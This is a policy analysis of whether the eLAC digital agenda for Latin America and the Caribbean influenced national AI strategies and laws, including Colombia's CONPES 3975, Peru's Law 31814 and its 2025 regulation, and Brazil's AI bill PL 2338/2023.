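# eLAC's influence on national AI strategies and laws in Latin America

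## What eLAC is and how its influence can be tested

The Digital Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean, or eLAC, is a series of non-binding plans in which the region's governments set common aims for digital policy. They agreed the first in 2005 and have replaced it every two to five years since. Each plan is named after the year it ends; eLAC2026, for example, dates from 2024. The United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish) serves as technical secretariat. The early plans dealt with internet access, schools and online government services. The plans began to cover artificial intelligence after 2015, at about the time Colombia, Uruguay, Chile, Brazil and Peru began to write their own AI strategies and laws. Whether the regional plans shaped those national texts depends on how eLAC works and on who else was offering governments ideas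 about AI.

### From the World Summit to eLAC2018

eLAC grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations summit on information technology and development that met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. The region had made an early start. Brazil and ECLAC convened its governments in Florianópolis in July 2000, as ECLAC's web page *eLAC* recounts, and a second declaration followed at Bávaro, in the Dominican Republic, in January 2003. In June 2005 ministers gathered in Rio de Janeiro to prepare for Tunis. They attached the first regional plan, eLAC2007, to their *Rio de Janeiro Commitment* (2005).

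The plan was meant to be smaller and quicker than the summit's global plan. Most of the summit's goals ran to 2015, and *Del eLAC2007 hacia el eLAC2010* (Hilbert, Jordan and Othmer, 2007), a set of slides for an ECLAC consultation, counts 67 principles and 167 broad goals from the summit. According to ECLAC's newsletter of early 2008, eLAC2007 had 30 goals and 70 lines of action, which 33 countries had drafted for themselves with a two-year deadline.

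Eight more agendas have followed. Twenty-four countries approved the latest, eLAC2028, in São Paulo days ago, and Brazil took the chair, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026).

| Agenda | Adopted | Place |
|---|---|---|
| eLAC2007 | June 2005 | Rio de Janeiro |
| eLAC2010 | February 2008 | San Salvador |
| eLAC2015 | November 2010 | Lima |
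| eLAC2018 | August 2015 | Mexico City |
| eLAC2020 | April 2018 | Cartagena de Indias |
| eLAC2022 | November 2020 | Online, with Ecuador presiding |
| eLAC2024 | November 2022 | Montevideo |
| eLAC2026 | November 2024 | Santiago |
| eLAC2028 | By 3 December 2026 | São Paulo |

(A further conference, in Montevideo in 2013, reaffirmed eLAC2015 and added a work plan.)

The 2015 agenda was the last one without AI. Eighteen countries approved it, according to ECLAC's *Countries in the Region Agree to Continue Strengthening Regional Cooperation* (2015). ECLAC's *Digital Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean (eLAC2018)* (2015) has 23 objectives in five areas, covering topics from radio spectrum to telework, and none mentions artificial intelligence. The closest references are to big data analytics, in the introduction, and to sharing experience of "cutting-edge" technologies, in one objective.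 eLAC therefore offered governments no AI commitment to follow before April 2018.

### Who does what

ECLAC's *Digital Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean (eLAC2026)* (2024) describes four levels of coordination, with ECLAC supporting all of them.

The Ministerial Conference is eLAC's highest body. It adopts each agenda, evaluates progress and can change eLAC's institutional structure. Much of the drafting is done before it meets. ECLAC's *Digital Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean (eLAC2022)* explains, for example, that the proposal for eLAC2022 drew on a survey of focal points and observers, consultation with working groups and a review of documents. National officials therefore had input into the text well before ministers approved it.

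Between conferences, the Presiding Officers run eLAC by supervising activities, approving working groups and drawing up a programme of work. Under the rules, they should include two representatives from each of four subregions. In November 2024, the conference elected Chile to the chair, with Uruguay, Peru, Colombia, Brazil, Trinidad and Tobago, and the Dominican Republic as vice-chairs, according to ECLAC's *Report of the Ninth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2025). If eLAC influenced any country's AI policy in that period, it should have influenced policy in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Peru and Uruguay. But these governments were also the best placed to put their own policy into the regional text.

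Each country names an institution or official as its focal point. The focal point organises the country's participation, makes sure it is represented at meetings and finds coordinators for working groups. The list of its main functions does not include carrying out the agenda at home or reporting on it.

Working groups take on particular tasks under a coordinator, and the countries choose their members. Virginia Pardo of AGESIC, Uruguay's digital government agency, told the 2024 conference that the groups had worked on AI, among other subjects, over the previous two years.

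ECLAC prepares the meetings, writes studies and compiles indicators. It has no authority over member governments, but it may have higher standing than eLAC, the agenda it serves. For *Análisis de participación e incidencia en el proceso eLAC* (2008), two civil-society organisations, the Instituto del Tercer Mundo (ITeM) and the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), asked people active in the region's technology policy to name the most important actors. ECLAC came first with 27 mentions, and eLAC came seventh with nine. Evidence that a government listened to ECLAC is therefore not enough to show that it followed eLAC.

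### What a government takes on

Adopting an eLAC agenda creates no legal duty. The November 2024 declaration contains seven resolutions. In two of them, governments adopted eLAC2026 and promised to keep strengthening regional cooperation under it; the other five recognise or thank participants. None requires a government to pass a law, set aside money or report on what it has done at home.

The targets are just as loose. A note to the target list in eLAC2026 describes the benchmarks as "regional rather than national". One target is for six countries, up from three in 2023, to rank as "pioneers" in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), which Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence and ECLAC produce. The target does not name the six, so no single government can be said to have missed it. The objectives are not addressed to anyone in particular either. The one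 on ethical frameworks for AI calls for "guidelines and regulations" without specifying who should issue them or by when.

eLAC is a political undertaking. The ministers in Rio called their objectives "useful benchmarks" and allowed for different national circumstances. Ten years later, ECLAC described that first plan as "a regional vision and a political commitment". *La Agenda Digital Regional eLAC* (Llinás Vargas, 2026), a presentation by the head of ECLAC's productive development division, describes eLAC as an "institutional arrangement" (*arreglo institucional*). A government that joins has to name a focal point and can expect ECLAC to publish figures on its progress, but it otherwise decides for itself what to do.

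### How a non-binding agenda could change national policy

Officials drafting a national strategy can borrow aims and phrases that neighbouring governments have already agreed, and can cite that agreement when colleagues object. Shared wording is the easiest route of influence to look for, because it appears in the documents.

Exchange between officials leaves much less written evidence of influence. Costa Rica's 2024 delegation included two science ministry officials responsible for AI, and Brazil's included the coordinator for responsible AI at the ministry of management. Officials in such posts can compare drafts and learn what went wrong in other countries. Those lessons may appear in a national plan that contains no eLAC wording.

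ECLAC also gives technical assistance. Its school for policymakers had completed ten editions by November 2024, as ECLAC (2024) told the UN's commission on science and technology. In 2024 ECLAC also opened a policy laboratory with German cooperation. According to ECLAC's briefing note *eLAC* (2026), the laboratory has produced guides for AI projects in the public sector and methods for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products or rules.

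The last route is published measurement. ECLAC opened its Digital Development Observatory in 2022, and a government that ranks low in a table may act to climb. Measured progress is weak evidence of influence, however. ECLAC's monitoring of eLAC2007 found that the region had advanced on 15 of 27 quantifiable goals, but internet access was spreading worldwide in those years, with or without a regional plan.

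The laboratory, the observatory and the ILIA are all newer than the first national AI strategies, which date from 2019 to 2021. eLAC could therefore have influenced those strategies only through the wording of its documents, its meetings, and ECLAC's older training and advice.

Influence can also run the other way, when a government writes its own policy into the regional text. Hilbert and colleagues list national strategies and programmes first among eLAC's sources of inspiration. For eLAC2010, ECLAC first surveyed experts, and El Salvador, as host, turned the results into a draft that also included goals from member countries. The draft had 66 goals at the start of November 2007 and more than 80 by the middle of December. Goal 7, on virtual reality as a tool against discrimination, reflected a project that a technical institute in Haiti had begun about three years earlier. Someone who compared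 the two without checking the dates could have wrongly concluded that the idea came from eLAC. John Gillette, who represented Trinidad and Tobago in the talks, said the work had "a lot in common with what we're doing within our own countries", but this would be expected whether the ideas came from eLAC or from its member countries.

People who knew eLAC in its early years rated its overall relevance as middling. Of the 56 who answered ITeM and APC's question about it, 34% chose high or very high, 45% medium and 21% low. These ratings are probably generous, because the two organisations invited 286 people already active in the field, only 85 responded, and 29 of those left this question blank.

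### Four tests

One test of influence is which text came first, since a commitment cannot have shaped a measure that was already written. Adoption dates do not always settle this, because drafts can circulate earlier. El Salvador put the draft of eLAC2010 online for comment at least two months before ministers met, and governments often open their own draft strategies to consultation too. Even if the eLAC commitment came first, the order alone does not show that it influenced the measure.

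One test is whether the national text cites eLAC or ECLAC. A citation shows that the drafters knew of the work. Citing ECLAC is weaker evidence of eLAC's influence than citing eLAC itself, because ECLAC publishes much research and many statistics unrelated to the eLAC agenda. A missing citation is weaker evidence against influence in a law than in a strategy, because laws seldom list their sources.

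One test is whether the same officials worked on both eLAC and the national AI strategy or law. Conference reports name the delegates, so researchers can check this, but an overlap shows only that there was an opportunity for influence. Brazil's eleven delegates in 2024 came from five ministries, the data protection authority and the telecommunications regulator. None came from Congress, where senators were then debating an AI bill.

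*Does another source explain the content better?* This is the hardest of the four questions to answer. *Public policies for the information society* (Guerra and Jordán, 2010), a study for ECLAC, compared national digital agendas with the eLAC plan. Such a comparison can show how similar two texts are, but not where the similarity came from.

In its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, asks those who develop and use AI to make all reasonable efforts to minimise biased or discriminatory outcomes and to avoid reinforcing them. The objective on ethical frameworks in eLAC2026 includes "mitigating bias and avoiding the reproduction of inequalities in the digital environment". If a ministry published a strategy in 2025 that promised to reduce bias and not to deepen inequality, either text would explain the promise.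 UNESCO's is three years older, and eLAC2026 may have drawn on it, so the idea could have reached the ministry directly from UNESCO, through eLAC, or from a third document that influenced both.

A phrase specific to ECLAC would be better evidence. eLAC2026 refers repeatedly to the "real and effective use" of technology and to the region's "development traps", and Llinás Vargas uses the same terms. A national AI strategy that repeated them would suggest ECLAC's influence, although it could have taken them from ECLAC's studies as easily as from the eLAC agenda.

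### The rival sources

Three outside texts could also explain what the national AI strategies and laws contain. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. They are non-binding and cover well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, and they include recommendations for governments. Chile was a member, and Colombia, Brazil and Peru signed up as non-members, so four of the five countries had endorsed the Principles before most of them had an AI strategy.

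UNESCO's Recommendation followed in November 2021, backed by its member states, which include every eLAC government. It is also non-binding, but it is longer and more detailed, and UNESCO helps countries assess how ready they are to apply it.

The EU AI Act is binding law, but only for the European market. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024, so legislators elsewhere had three years to study the draft. It is the best-known example of risk-based regulation: it bans a few uses of AI, places heavy duties on those it classes as high-risk and leaves most others alone. eLAC2026 has no risk tiers or list of banned uses, so a bill that contains both must have taken them from another source. The EU's influence on eLAC itself predates the Act. One of ITeM and APC's interviewees said the eLAC process would not have existed without the EU's financial support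 for ECLAC.

UNESCO and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, support a separate series of ministerial summits on the ethics of AI that is easy to mistake for part of eLAC. The first summit, in October 2023, produced a Santiago Declaration, and the second, in Montevideo in 2024, produced another declaration. UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) treats the two declarations as the foundation for the third summit, in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026.

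SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries approved a declaration there with a roadmap for 2026–2027. Its five pillars are governance and regulation; talent and the future of work; protection of vulnerable groups; environment and climate; and infrastructure. The declaration makes an existing working group permanent so it can coordinate and monitor the roadmap, and commits ministers to meet every year. It also creates a regional group of disinformation specialists. Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, said the most important indicator is how many countries turn the commitments into public policy. eLAC's influence could be tested the same way, by how many countries turn its commitments into policy.

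The two forums draw on the same governments. Chile hosted the first ethics summit and, a year later, eLAC's conference. Uruguay hosted the second summit while it chaired eLAC's Presiding Officers. Shared officials will therefore often not be enough to show which forum had the influence. Differences in vocabulary may be better evidence in future. Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor in Uruguay, told SciDev.Net that the word "sovereignty" was missing from the Santo Domingo agreement, whereas digital sovereignty is the regional priority of eLAC2028, according to TeleSemana's *América Latina adopta la agenda eLAC2028 con la soberanía digital como prioridad* (2026).

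Two documents are called the Santiago Declaration: UNESCO's, from October 2023, and one that eLAC's conference adopted in November 2024. Three paragraphs of the eLAC declaration's preamble are about AI. The preamble mentions the region's "joint efforts" on AI governance but not UNESCO or the earlier declaration. A national document that cites "the Santiago Declaration" without a date could refer to either, unless it was written before November 2024, in which case it must refer to UNESCO's.

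## The first national AI strategies, 2019–2021

eLAC had no wording on AI until November 2020, and then it had one goal. By that time Colombia had approved a national AI policy and Uruguay had drafted a strategy for AI in government. Brazil and Chile published theirs in 2021, with the goal already in force.

### The AI wording of eLAC2020 and eLAC2022

Ministers approved eLAC2020 in Cartagena on 20 April 2018. CEPAL's *Agenda Digital para América Latina y el Caribe (eLAC2020)* (2018) lists 30 objectives in seven areas but never contains the words "artificial intelligence". The closest is Objective 21, in which governments agreed to "promote the convergent use of different types of emerging technologies" when they make policy and design digital services, in the English wording of ECLAC's *Programme of Regional Cooperation Activities of the Digital Agenda for Latin America* (2018).

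Speakers at the conference did discuss AI. ECLAC's *Informe de la Sexta Conferencia Ministerial sobre la Sociedad de la Información* (2018) records that Mario Cimoli, then ECLAC's acting deputy executive secretary, listed it among the advanced technologies the region should use. David Luna, Colombia's minister for information and communications technology (ICT), counted it among the challenges countries should face together. A panel on emerging technologies advised governments to regulate with caution and flexibility. None of this appears in the agenda or the Cartagena Declaration, which refers only to "emerging technologies". One reason may be that governments had agreed on a preliminary version of eLAC2020 in Santiago eight months earlier.

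Mexico's conduct suggests another reason. When it launched the region's first national AI strategy in March 2018, a month before Cartagena, it had chaired eLAC's follow-up work for three years. The OECD's *LAC Artificial Intelligence strategies*, a chapter of a 2022 report with CAF, lists the forums in which Mexico planned to lead on AI. The list omits eLAC but includes the OECD, the G20 and a new working group in the Network of e-Government of Latin America and the Caribbean (GEALC Network), which brings together the heads of digital government agencies.

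The eLAC2020 programme of activities, which the Presiding Officers drew up in July 2018, lists two activities under Objective 21, neither of which mentions AI. One is a frame of reference for using emerging technologies in public policy and digital services, and the other is a project on electronic transactions across borders.

AI first appears in eLAC2022, in Goal 22. Governments agreed to consider using emerging technologies, above all AI and 5G, in a "convergent and interoperable" way, taking account of ethics, impartiality, transparency, accountability, security, privacy and non-discrimination. Of the 39 goals ECLAC listed, only Goal 22 names AI.

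Neither eLAC2020 nor eLAC2022 called for a national AI strategy or an AI law, and neither had a target that measured progress on AI. In both agendas, governments did call for broadband plans with concrete, measurable targets and for strategies and laws against cybercrime. Ministers could therefore cite a specific regional objective to support a broadband plan, but to support an AI strategy they had, after 2020, only an invitation to consider using the technology.

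### Colombia's CONPES 3975

Colombia is the best place to look for eLAC's influence, because it was running eLAC when it wrote its policy. The National Council for Economic and Social Policy (CONPES) approved the *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (CONPES 3975) on 8 November 2019. Its cover lists the National Planning Department, the ICT ministry and the Administrative Department of the Presidency.

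One of the policy's four objectives concerns AI. The other three concern barriers to digital technology, conditions for innovation, and skills. The policy also sets out 14 principles for AI, which lean towards building a market. The first is to create a Colombian market for AI, and the third would have the state produce evidence of need before it regulates. The fourth recommends regulatory experiments and a risk-based approach to governing AI, well over a year before the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act. The seventh concerns an ethical framework.

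The heading of conditions for AI covers twenty actions, each with a responsible body and dates. The ICT ministry and the Presidency were to design the ethical framework between January and November 2020 and develop standards for inclusive AI systems by December 2021. The Presidency was also to help supervisory agencies set up regulatory sandboxes by the end of 2022. By December 2020, the labour ministry was to produce a study of AI's effect on jobs, and the planning department was to produce a report on rules that affected the AI market.

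The policy's budget of 121,619 million pesos for 2019 to 2022 covers the whole digital programme, and the education and ICT ministries account for almost four-fifths of it. Colciencias, the science agency, was to open a funding line for AI research, plan the transfer of AI knowledge to companies and recruit experts from abroad, yet the budget table shows no money for it. Government bodies were to report progress every six months and submit a closing report in June 2023. Colombia's second AI policy, of February 2025, builds on this one, according to Digital Watch's *Colombia’s national AI policy*.

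Colombia's policy does not describe any public consultation during its drafting. It schedules working groups with scientists and academics, but these are for the later ethical framework.

Colombia passes the test of shared officials, at least at the level of institutions, because the same ministry worked on both eLAC and the national AI policy. The ICT minister hosted the 2018 conference in Cartagena, where governments elected Colombia chair. ECLAC's *Countries of Latin America and the Caribbean Commit to Spearheading the Digital* (2018) gives the term as 2018 to 2020, so Colombia was chair when the council approved the AI policy, CONPES 3975. The ICT ministry presented eLAC's programme of activities in July 2018 (MinTIC, 2018) and later co-wrote the policy.

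It is less clear whether the same people worked on both eLAC2020 and the AI policy. David Luna was minister in April 2018, Juan Sebastián Rozo in July 2018 and Sylvia Constaín in November 2019. Iván Duque became president in August 2018, so different governments negotiated eLAC2020 and approved the AI policy. Civil servants may well have stayed on, but neither the programme of activities nor CONPES 3975 names the officials who drafted it.

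The timing leaves little room for eLAC to have influenced CONPES 3975. eLAC2020 came a year and a half earlier but contained no AI commitment, and eLAC2022 came a year later. CEPAL's *Propuesta Agenda Digital para América Latina y el Caribe eLAC2022*, an earlier version of the second agenda with 29 objectives, dates from July 2019. As chair, Colombia was well placed to see it four months before the council met. The proposal could therefore have had some influence, but the references in CONPES 3975 add no evidence that it did.

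eLAC does not appear anywhere in the policy. ECLAC appears as the source of a single study, from 2016, which the drafters cite for the point that governments need to prepare for the digital transformation. The study's title describes a move from the internet of consumption to the internet of production, and Cimoli used the same formula in Cartagena. ECLAC's thinking had evidently reached Bogotá, though officials could have found it in any library. UNESCO is absent too; its Recommendation was still two years away. The drafters mention the EU in passing, beside China and the United States, as an economy that expects growth from AI and treats it as a priority.

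By comparison, the OECD appears throughout the document, and the bibliography lists seven of its works. Part of the diagnosis is that Colombia had not yet implemented the OECD's AI Principles, which it had endorsed that year. The ethical framework was to follow those principles, and the last of the 20 AI actions is a plan to track how Colombia carries out the OECD's recommendations. The drafters state where they got their ideas, which is stronger evidence of influence than similar wording.

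The policy also drew on other sources. Its central idea, a "fourth industrial revolution", comes from Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, and several of its AI actions are carried out through a Colombian centre allied with the Forum. Colombia's National Development Plan for 2018–2022 had already made digital transformation one of its main themes and listed AI among the technologies to adopt.

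CONPES 3975 and eLAC overlap outside AI. Colombia coordinated eLAC's working group on the digital economy, whose programme covered online trade by small firms, venture capital and electronic payments. CONPES 3975 includes actions on all three. But Colombia probably influenced eLAC at least as much as eLAC influenced Colombia. The eLAC programme presents Apps.co, a Colombian scheme for digital start-ups, as a model for the region, and according to CONPES 3975, Colombia was already running the scheme under its digital plan for 2014–2018.

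The last of the 14 principles commits Colombia to constant exchange with the international community on AI, "especially" in its own region, but doesn't mention eLAC, the regional forum that Colombia chaired. This was the obvious place to mention it, so the omission is hard to explain if eLAC mattered much to the drafters.

### Uruguay's strategy for digital government

Uruguay's digital government agency, AGESIC, wrote a narrower document. According to the OECD, Uruguay was the only country in the region with a strategy devoted to transforming the public sector through AI. The strategy has four pillars: governance of AI in public administration, skills, responsible use, and digital citizenship. The eight objectives under these pillars include technical guides for good use, algorithmic transparency, and action plans for strategic sectors. The strategy generally has no time frames, and some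 of its goals are too loose to measure. It also lacks clear funding mechanisms, which the OECD found only in Colombia's strategy.

The OECD compares the contents of the strategies but does not trace their references to regional agreements. The citation test therefore remains unresolved for Uruguay, Brazil and Chile, though the other tests still help.

Uruguay began this work in 2019, when eLAC2020 was in force. Of the four countries' strategies, Uruguay's is the closest in subject to Objective 21, which was also about public policy and digital services. AGESIC also had access to eLAC, since Uruguay was among the Presiding Officers from 2018 and Diego Pastorín, a director general at the Presidency, to which AGESIC belongs, spoke on the Cartagena panel about digital agendas. But Objective 21 never mentions AI, so it cannot explain a strategy with detailed aims for AI. At most, it gave AGESIC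 a reason to think that Uruguay's neighbours would be interested.

Other governments in the region were interested in Uruguay's work on AI, but the contact went through the GEALC Network rather than eLAC. AGESIC, Uruguay's digital government agency, started a hackathon on AI for public services, the IA-CKATÓN, which spread to Chile, the Dominican Republic, Panama, Paraguay and Peru. The national winners met in a final at the GEALC Network's annual meeting.

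Uruguay could also have influenced eLAC. Its strategy has nine principles: purpose, general interest, human rights, transparency, responsibility, ethics, added value, privacy by design and security. Five of the seven factors in Goal 22 of eLAC2022 have close counterparts among these principles, and Uruguay was a Presiding Officer while ECLAC and the governments were preparing that agenda. However, the OECD's Principles include many of the same ideas, so both texts may have drawn on them instead.

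### Brazil and Chile after Goal 22

Brazil's science ministry published the national AI strategy, EBIA, in April 2021, less than five months after ministers adopted eLAC2022. The strategy has nine themes, from legislation and ethical use to public security. According to the OECD, it largely lacks measurable goals and time frames, except for a target of using AI in at least 12 public services by 2022.

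The ministry opened a public consultation on the strategy in December 2019, eleven months before Goal 22 was finalised, so the timing is only superficially more favourable to eLAC's influence here than in Colombia. However, ECLAC made its first proposal for eLAC2022 a few months before the consultation, so the order of events does not rule out that influence.

Brazil was also a Presiding Officer from 2018 and led or co-led two working groups, on the regional digital market and on internet governance. Thiago Camargo Lopes, the secretary for digital policy at the ministry that later produced EBIA, sat on the Cartagena panel on emerging technologies, where he would have heard the case for promoting AI and the advice to regulate it with care.

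He could not have brought home a framework for an AI strategy from eLAC, because eLAC did not have one. The OECD did, and EBIA is based on the OECD's five principles for responsible AI. Brazil was also in touch with UNESCO about AI. In December 2019, the month the consultation opened, UNESCO and Brazilian partners held a regional forum on the subject.

Chile's science ministry issued the National AI Policy in October 2021, almost a year after eLAC2022. The policy has three parts, on enabling factors, on development and adoption, and on ethics, regulation and social effects. According to the OECD, its action plan makes progress measurable and gives each action a responsible body and a start date, but no deadline. The OECD also found that the policy focuses on industry and covers AI in government less than other strategies in the region do.

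Of the four countries, Chile has the strategy that most clearly followed the eLAC goal in time, but it also has the weakest institutional link to eLAC. Goal 22 was in force for the last eleven months of Chile's work on the strategy. However, Chile was not among the Presiding Officers elected in 2018, and Piero Guasta, the Chilean who moderated a panel at Cartagena, worked on trade at the foreign ministry.

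The Chilean policy's attention to gender in AI research and development, which the OECD singles out, is weak evidence of eLAC's influence. Chile's measure concerns who does AI research and how, whereas Goal 18 of eLAC2022 is a general promise of leadership and full access to emerging digital technologies for women and girls. Chile's officials also had the OECD's AI Principles to work from before Goal 22 existed.

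| Document | eLAC wording on AI at the time | Presiding Officer from 2018 | Dates and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, CONPES 3975 (November 2019) | None | Yes, as chair | Start and end dates; budget by institution |
| Uruguay, AI strategy for digital government (2019–2020) | None while AGESIC was drafting in 2019 | Yes | Few dates; no clear funding |
| Brazil, EBIA (April 2021) | Goal 22 | Yes | Few dates; no clear funding |
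| Chile, National AI Policy (October 2021) | Goal 22 | No | Start dates only; no clear funding |

Colombia, Uruguay and Brazil served together among eLAC's Presiding Officers, but they produced very different strategies. Colombia's was a costed plan for building a market, Uruguay's was a guide for public administration, and Brazil's was a broad statement of aims. One would expect the three to be more alike if eLAC had been driving them.

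### The OECD and CAF's finding of 2022

When the OECD and CAF reviewed the region's AI policies in 2022, they found that its governments did not have "any shared strategies, commitments or other agreements" to support a common approach to AI. This is slightly too strong, because Goal 22 was in force and was a commitment, though a weak one. Governments had adopted it together, and it named AI and seven factors they should weigh when using it.

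The finding is right by the OECD's standard, which is more demanding than Goal 22. The OECD's examples include a 2018 declaration in which all EU members undertook to raise Europe's AI capacity and secure a suitable legal and ethical framework, followed by a coordinated plan with joint actions. Ten Nordic and Baltic governments had pledged to improve skills and access to data and to develop ethical guidelines. Goal 22 covers 5G as well as AI and requires neither joint action nor guidelines. A government could comply by considering AI and deciding not to act.

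In the chapter's discussion of regional collaboration, the OECD credits the GEALC Network, the Uruguayan hackathon, UNESCO's forum in Brazil, a conference organised by Latin American researchers at MIT, and an Inter-American Development Bank initiative that had adopted the OECD's Principles. It does not mention eLAC. This omission is more telling than the chapter's finding, and ignorance is unlikely to explain it, since CAF was a partner in eLAC's training programme for public officials between 2018 and 2020.

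eLAC may deserve a small share of the credit that went to others. Its 2018 programme gave the GEALC Network the work on digital government and on big data in public administration, so some of what the OECD admired in that network took place under an eLAC heading. But the network dates from 2003, two years before the first eLAC plan, and its members had their own reasons to meet.

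## Peru's AI law and Brazil's AI bill, 2022–2026

Governments adopted eLAC2024 in Montevideo on 18 November 2022. By then Peru's Congress had an AI bill in committee, and a commission of jurists in Brazil was about to submit one to the Senate.

Only one of the agenda's 31 goals, Goal 13, mentions artificial intelligence. ECLAC's *Report of the Eighth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2023) records that governments agreed in that goal to promote emerging technologies for productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, "safeguarding the protection of human rights and the ethical use of technology". eLAC2022 had listed seven factors to weigh, so the regional wording on safeguards became less detailed just as legislators were starting to write binding rules.

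Goal 9 comes closest to a commitment to regulate. It calls for an updated legal framework that gives legal certainty and protects people's rights in the digital environment, but it covers digital law in general, so a minister could cite it in support of almost any digital bill. The framework was also to be based on "internationally-agreed principles", which a drafter working on AI would have looked for at the OECD or UNESCO. None of the agenda's ten targets measures AI policy, though one counts national cybersecurity strategies, which were to rise from 13 to 20.

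### Peru's Law 31814

The Peruvian bill is older than eLAC2024. Congress sent it to two committees on 23 August 2022, according to *Informe N° D000066-2022-CONCYTEC-DEGC*, a report by CONCYTEC, Peru's science and technology council (Córdova Yamauchi, 2022). Four weeks later, governments met in Quito to prepare the regional agenda. The report shows that the bill already had its final purpose, which was to promote AI as part of the country's digital transformation, putting people first, in a safe environment that ensures ethical, sustainable, transparent, replicable and responsible use.

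Peru published the law in July 2023. The short text sets out six principles: risk-based security standards, the participation of many kinds of actor, internet governance, a digital society, ethical development and privacy. It makes the Presidency of the Council of Ministers (PCM), through its Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, the national authority that directs, evaluates and supervises the use of AI. It doesn't define risk levels, ban any use or set fines, and it leaves the details to a regulation that the executive was to write.

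Two of the principles, on involving many actors and on internet governance, resemble eLAC's language. Goal 30 of eLAC2024, for example, refers to "multi-stakeholder forums on Internet governance". But this vocabulary has been common in digital policy since the World Summit on the Information Society, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Peru's legislators took it from eLAC.

The committee explained its last changes to the bill in the text it put to the vote, Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023). At Congressman Cueto's request, it replaced a principle of "supervised security" with a risk-based one, so that later rules could fit the nature and context of each use. It also took its definition of AI from the OECD, and its separate definition of an AI system follows the OECD's 2019 wording almost exactly. Neither the committee nor CONCYTEC's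 officials mentioned eLAC or the EU. The officials supported the bill and wanted a national AI programme with its own annual budget. The foreign institution they mentioned was the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### The regulation of 2025

The executive took two years to write the law's implementing regulations. The PCM published a draft in 2024, held a second consultation between 25 November and 6 December of that year, and issued the final text on 9 September 2025 as the *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025). It has been in force since 22 January 2026, according to Osterling's *Entra en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

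The regulation sorts uses of AI into three levels, as the Peruvian digital-rights group Hiperderecho (2025) explains: prohibited, high-risk and, for everything else, acceptable. The prohibited uses are:

- manipulating people's decisions by deception or by exploiting their vulnerabilities;
- giving machines the capacity to kill without human supervision, in civilian settings;
- mass surveillance that has no legal basis or a disproportionate effect on rights;
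- inferring traits such as ethnic origin, political opinion or sexual orientation from biometric data, and scoring people in ways that lead to discrimination;
- identifying people by biometrics in real time in public spaces in order to categorise them, with exceptions for authentication and for investigating serious crimes;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a profile or personality traits.

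High-risk uses include running critical infrastructure, assessing schoolchildren, hiring and dismissing workers, deciding who receives social benefits or credit, and guiding medical diagnosis. A developer or organisation that uses such a system must tell users beforehand what it is for and what kinds of decision it can make. Trained staff must be able to stop or overrule it where it could significantly affect people in areas such as health, education, justice and finance. Private firms must also keep a record of the system's data sources, logic and expected social effects. Public bodies have further duties, including security audits and the publication of publicly funded source code.

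The deadlines run from publication. The three branches of government had one year to comply, as did larger private firms using AI in health, education, justice, security, economy and finance, so the first deadlines passed in September 2026. Regional governments and public universities have two years, and larger municipalities have three. Smaller municipalities may choose whether to comply. Deadlines for private uses in the remaining sectors range from two to four years. The government provided no extra money for compliance.

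Enforcement of Peru's law is weak. The secretariat can ask for information, issue alerts and report negligent officials to the comptroller general, but it must refer other violations to bodies such as the data protection or consumer protection authority. Some legislators have proposed stricter rules. One bill in Congress would make breaches of the law and its regulation punishable, and another would require suppliers to register high-risk systems before selling them (Congreso de la República, 2025).

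### Brazil's PL 2338/2023

Brazil has spent longer than Peru on a more demanding bill and still has no AI law. The president of the Senate created the commission of jurists in 2022 to help merge several earlier AI bills, according to the report of the Senado Federal's later AI committee. The jurists delivered their draft in December 2022, within weeks of the Montevideo conference. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced it as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023.

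According to the bill's explanatory statement, the jurists held public hearings and asked the Senate's staff for a study of AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries. This is good evidence that they read widely about foreign regulation, though it does not by itself show which country's rules they preferred. The citation test remains unresolved for the much longer committee reports.

In August 2023 the Senate set up a temporary committee, which considered the bill together with all other AI proposals. The committee approved a revised text on 5 December 2024, after the government and opposition reached a deal (Brasil de Fato, 2024). They had disagreed over passages that required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation, and the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed some of them. The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December, after nearly 200 amendments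 (Brasil de Fato, 2024).

The approved text bans autonomous weapons and systems of "excessive risk", such as those that exploit people's vulnerabilities or predict crimes from personality traits. It lists high-risk uses in fields such as education, employment, health and justice. Anyone affected by an AI system has the right to privacy, to protection from unlawful discrimination and to know that they are dealing with an AI system. People affected by high-risk systems can also ask for an explanation, contest the result and have a human review it.

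Brazil's bill would make the data protection authority, the ANPD, the coordinator of a national system of regulators. It would allow fines of up to 2% of a company's turnover in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per violation.

Senators softened the jurists' draft in some places and strengthened it in others. The original required suppliers to assess the risk of every system before release, but the approved version makes this optional for most. The final list of high-risk systems also leaves out the algorithms that select and recommend content on social media, which drafts from 2024 had included. The Senate strengthened the draft by naming the ANPD as regulator, a choice the original had left to the government. The original also allowed some institutions to mine copyrighted works for data, and the Senate added payment for authors whose works companies use to train commercial systems.

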